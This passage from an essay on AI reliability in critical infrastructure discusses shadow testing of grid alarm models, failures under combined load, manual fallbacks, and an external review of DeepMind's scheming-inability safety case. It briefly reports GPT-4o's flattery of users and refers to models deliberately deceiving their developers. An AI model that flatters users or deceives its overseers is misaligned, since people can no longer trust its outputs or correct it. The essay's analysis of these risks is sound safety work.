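Engineers can instead run the new version alongside the old one on the same alarms, without showing anyone its labels. If the two disagree on 1% of 10,000 daily alarms, engineers have 100 cases a day to examine. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make. It also works better for testing advice than action, because the new version's choices are never carried out, so engineers can't see how it would respond to their effects.

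OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is stronger evidence for keeping an old version than for running small trials. A trial with users had not exposed the new model's flattery, which ended when OpenAI restored the old model.

### Testing under combined loads

CAISO's developers tested each of Genie's specialised agents individually to avoid fabricated answers, according to Energy Central. This is a sensible start because a fault in one agent is easier to find when the others aren't running. But individual tests can miss problems that appear only in combination. Microsoft's gateways failed only when three ordinary conditions coincided, and each of OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o looked beneficial on its own.

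An alarm model could fail in the same way. Suppose a flood brings 1,000 alarms an hour. The model normally needs two seconds per alarm, but five when the alarms are complicated or its computers are busy.

| Conditions | Alarms per hour | Alarms the model can handle per hour | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Ordinary day | 417 | 1,800 | Keeps up |
| Alarm flood | 1,000 | 1,800 | Keeps up |
| Slow model | 417 | 720 | Keeps up |
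| Alarm flood and slow model | 1,000 | 720 | Falls behind by 280 an hour |

After three hours under the conditions in the last row, 840 alarms are waiting, and a new one will wait 70 minutes. A storm could easily cause both conditions, since it produces more alarms and more complicated ones. If an outside supplier runs the model, neighbouring utilities may also be sending it more work at the same time.

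Groups of agents can create extra load themselves. ASD and its partners describe a scenario in which a small fault in coordination makes agents repeatedly revise their plans and pass tasks to one another until the system runs short of capacity. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. To catch such problems, the agencies recommend testing an agent with different tools and levels of autonomy, both alone and alongside other agents.

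Choi lists two obstacles to good tests in the electricity industry. Grid data are often confidential, so developers have little to train on, and the most extreme events may never have appeared in the training data. Simulators help with both. Engineers can use them to create a storm that has never happened, although somebody has to think of that storm first.

Most of the tests described here failed, including Microsoft's own load tests. A utility can still find an alarm model's limit by adding alarms until the model falls behind, without predicting what will cause the load.

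### Returning to manual work

In November 2026 the FAA could fall back on a ground stop. CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to have a similar fallback, either conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to decide beforehand how poor the AI system's results must be before they switch to it. ASD and its partners add that an agent should stop and call in a person when it is uncertain.

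Stopping in the middle of a job can be dangerous. In the chemical reactor Leveson describes, the computer froze the controls as instructed, just when the plant needed more cooling water. An agent could do similar harm by stopping halfway through moving customers from one power line to another. Designers therefore have to define a safe stopping point for each task, and the agent may need to finish or undo a step to reach it. Engineers also need a way to withdraw every agent's permissions at once, or people and agents may make conflicting repairs, as Hochstein fears.

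Switching off an alarm model would return all 10,000 daily alarms to the operators. If they were used to seeing 500 a day, their work would increase twentyfold, probably during an emergency. The utility would need extra staff or a conventional list of priorities to fall back on, and someone would have to keep that list up to date for years while the model made it seem unnecessary.

Operators may also be out of practice. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and they recommend training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear. A utility could also switch the model off for one shift a month. Such exercises carry some risk, as Knight found after its disaster recovery exercise in 2011.

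The ground stop and the ability of many hospitals to work on paper after the CrowdStrike update are good evidence for having a safe state. Neither case shows how much rehearsal people need. The FAA's controllers also never had to work entirely without their tools.

### Why capability thresholds miss this risk

Many of AI developers' safety rules use *capability thresholds*, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer has committed to add safeguards. A threshold might concern how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Thresholds are a reasonable way to manage dangers that grow with ability. But none of the failures in Ohio, at Knight or at CrowdStrike required unusual ability, and a model far below every threshold could still wrongly dismiss ten alarms a day.

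Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework shows the gap. Six outside reviewers examined it alongside the company's *safety case* for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the framework sets capability levels for three kinds of risk:

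- misuse by people;
- AI research and development;
- misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

None of these is defined by where a customer installs the model. In other work, DeepMind has named mistakes as another kind of risk, but the reviewers found that its framework does not cover them. They concluded that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm without any misalignment.

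DeepMind's safety case relied partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited Knight and CrowdStrike as counterexamples. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample because it caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Knight is weaker because the reviewers defined severe harm as starting at a loss of $1 billion, more than twice what Knight lost. Both cases were also accidents, while the safety case was about deliberate deception by a model, so they are better evidence that the argument leaves out accidents than that it is wrong about deception.

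The reviewers also applied a car-industry method that rates a hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to it and how well someone could control it. All three depend on the component's position. They could not apply the method fully to Gemini because the safety case covered "internal deployment" at Google without specifying which teams would use the model or for what. A model that helps one team write reports is in a very different position from one that can change Search or Android.

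A developer could base a rule on a model's position in the same way. For instance, it might require a customer to have a hard limit and a tested fallback in place, and to show this before using a model as the only filter for emergency calls. The model's score on capability tests would still matter, but a higher score could raise or lower the risk, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but is also likely to receive more trust and authority.

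### Who should manage the risk?

Developers can reasonably reply that each industry's rules already cover accidents. The US Market Access Rule requires a broker to block erroneous orders whether a person, a router or an AI model produced them. Grid operators must have a monitor that warns them when their alarm processor fails. Neither rule exempts AI models, and regulators who know an industry are better placed than a software company to judge its dangers.

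The rules don't fully fit AI, though. A monitor that checks whether an alarm processor has failed may not detect one that is running but dismissing the wrong alarms. CISA and its partners note a lack of AI standards written for operational technology, and say AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires. Rules for one industry also do little about a model that many industries share. If a supplier's update degrades the model at banks, utilities and hospitals on the same day, each regulator sees only the effects in its own industry.

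Developers also can't see every use of their models, which is sometimes desirable. A tool such as SEA-IT runs on local computers, which keeps sensitive grid data away from outside companies. Customers may also reach a model through another firm's product. The organisation that installs a model usually knows the model's position best, so it should have most of the responsibility for limits and fallbacks.

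A developer can take some precautions without knowing where its model is used. CrowdStrike could have released its rules in stages without knowing which operating theatres depended on its software. An AI developer can likewise announce changes in advance, keep old versions available and publish error rates for common tasks. It can also ask large customers whether their use of a model could endanger anyone, which is cheaper and less intrusive than monitoring them.

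The most important objection is that AI may prevent more failures than it causes. In the alarm example, the model's ten mistakes a day should be compared with the number a person would make. If an operator facing 10,000 alarms alone would overlook 50 that mattered, even the unsupervised filter is a large improvement. MISO's operators missed working alarms in 2003, and the blackout might have been smaller if a person or a program had pointed them out. A regulator that keeps AI out of control rooms until it is nearly perfect could therefore make the grid less safe.

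That argument holds for the average number of failures, but the failures may also become more closely linked. Suppose 100 control rooms each overlook something serious once in ten years, independently. That makes ten failures a year, usually one at a time. If all 100 then adopt the same model and each fails only once in 50 years, the average falls to two a year. But if a flaw in the model causes all of those failures, they will happen in all 100 control rooms at once.

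If neighbouring grid operators use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, they cannot help each other much. In 2003, AEP was able to warn FirstEnergy because AEP's own equipment had recorded the trouble on their shared line. Operators can keep some of this protection by using different models, or at least by installing updates on different days.
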